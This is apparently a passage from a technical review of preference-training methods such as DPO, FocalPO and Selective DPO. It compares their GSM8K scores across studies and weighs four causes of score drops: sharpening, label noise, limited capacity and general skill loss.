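Three of the studies can be compared on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The last column of the table shows FocalPO for Liu and colleagues and Selective DPO for the other two teams.

| Team and model | Before preference training | DPO | Less emphasis on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.7 | 75.4 | 72.6 |
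| Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 38.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 30.5 | 28.5 |

Putting less weight on hard pairs gave a lower score than DPO in six of the eight rows, the same score in one and a higher score in one. Favouring easy pairs did not prevent losses in mathematics in these experiments, even where it raised win rates. Some of the differences may be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for a score near 75%. FocalPO's drop of 2.8 points on Llama-3 is suggestive, but its gain of 1.2 points on Mistral could easily be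 chance. Pang and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they used only 200 problems, and their standard error would then be over 3 points.

The largest drop is from 30.4 to 14.5, for Selective DPO on Mistral-7B. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Many of the difficult pairs involve mathematics, so removing them also removes most of the model's practice in it. The model also often found the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style, and the benchmark accepts only a fixed format. When the researchers kept the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6.

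Liu and colleagues attribute falling scores after preference training to an "alignment tax", a general loss of skills as a model learns to produce answers its judges prefer. In the table, plain DPO lowered Mistral-7B's score by 7 to 10 points in all three studies. But it raised the scores of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and hardly changed that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The loss therefore depends heavily on the starting model. It is also avoidable on Mistral-7B, where MixDPO scored 38.5, the same as before preference training. MixDPO's supervised stage may have helped to preserve the skill or the answer format.

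Results differed on other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, FocalPO beat DPO by 3.4 points with Llama-3 and 1.9 with Mistral. Averaging all the benchmarks would hide these opposite changes.

### Four causes of a drop

A drop in a model's scores after training with extra weight on hard pairs has at least four possible causes. Sharpening can suppress correct answers that were not the model's most likely ones. Label noise can teach it wrong preferences. The pairs may be too difficult for a model of its size. Preference training of any kind may also weaken skills that the data don't exercise.

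Label noise is a plausible cause of the drop, because weighting hard pairs also gives more weight to mislabelled ones. Gao and colleagues saw a larger drop on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla-7k. Their test of flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k is weak evidence against label noise, because flipping also makes correct labels wrong. If 30% of those roughly 2,800 labels had been wrong, there would have been 840 errors before the flip and 1,960 after it. The test therefore rules out most of the labels being wrong, but a minority of wrong labels could still have lowered performance.

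Gao and colleagues got better evidence from a more selective correction, in which they flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM's scores contradicted. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B, while Selective DPO, which removes hard pairs, raised it by 12.0 and 6.7. In that study, therefore, label errors that ArmoRM can detect explain little of the gain from removing hard pairs.

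Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had equal ratings, so the ratings gave no reason to prefer either. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% after training on pairs of highly rated responses, and to 7.6% after training on pairs of poorly rated ones. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively. Uninformative preferences can therefore harm performance, but the effect depends on the model.

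The evidence for limited capacity comes from Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained them on Argilla-7k from easy to difficult and fitted a curve to the win rate over ten runs per model. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the smallest model and 81% for the largest, a difference of about 1,200 pairs. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own. Both results suggest that difficulty depends partly on the model. But larger models may also respond differently to noise or to a given learning rate, so a difference between model sizes doesn't prove that capacity is the cause.

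Sharpening has the least direct evidence here, because win rates and single-answer scores can't detect it reliably. The most useful test is to sample many answers to each problem before and after training, and to group the problems by whether the starting model's most common answer was correct. Sharpening should raise pass@1 on problems where that answer was correct and lower pass@1 where it was wrong. A general loss of skills should lower pass@1 in both groups. The table shows this for the two problems in the first section's pass@k example.

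| Change | Pass@1, most likely answer correct | Pass@1, third most likely correct | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Sharpening at α = 2 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Correct answers lose 30% of their probability | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

This test needs no more training. It should use one set of samples to divide the problems and another to score them, since chance errors in the first set would otherwise distort the comparison. The scoring should also accept a correct answer in any format, or a change in style will be mistaken for a loss of skill.

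The remaining causes require more training runs. The experiment proposed for diversity, which multiplies only the weight of pairs with negative margins by 1, 2 or 4, provides a suitable base. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Additional run |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Opposite changes in the two groups of problems, growing with the multiplier | None |
| Label noise | The drop shrinks once the labels are clean | Independent raters recheck the lowest-margin pairs |
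| Limited capacity | The drop persists with clean labels but shrinks in larger models | Two or three sizes from one model family |
| General loss of skills | The drop is already present at a multiplier of 1 and grows with distance from the reference model | Runs compared at equal divergence from the reference model |

More than one cause can operate in the same run, so the order of the tests matters. The labels need checking before comparing model sizes, because a larger model can memorise wrong labels more easily. Training on noisy data might therefore reduce its performance more than a smaller model's, which would hide any benefit from its greater capacity.
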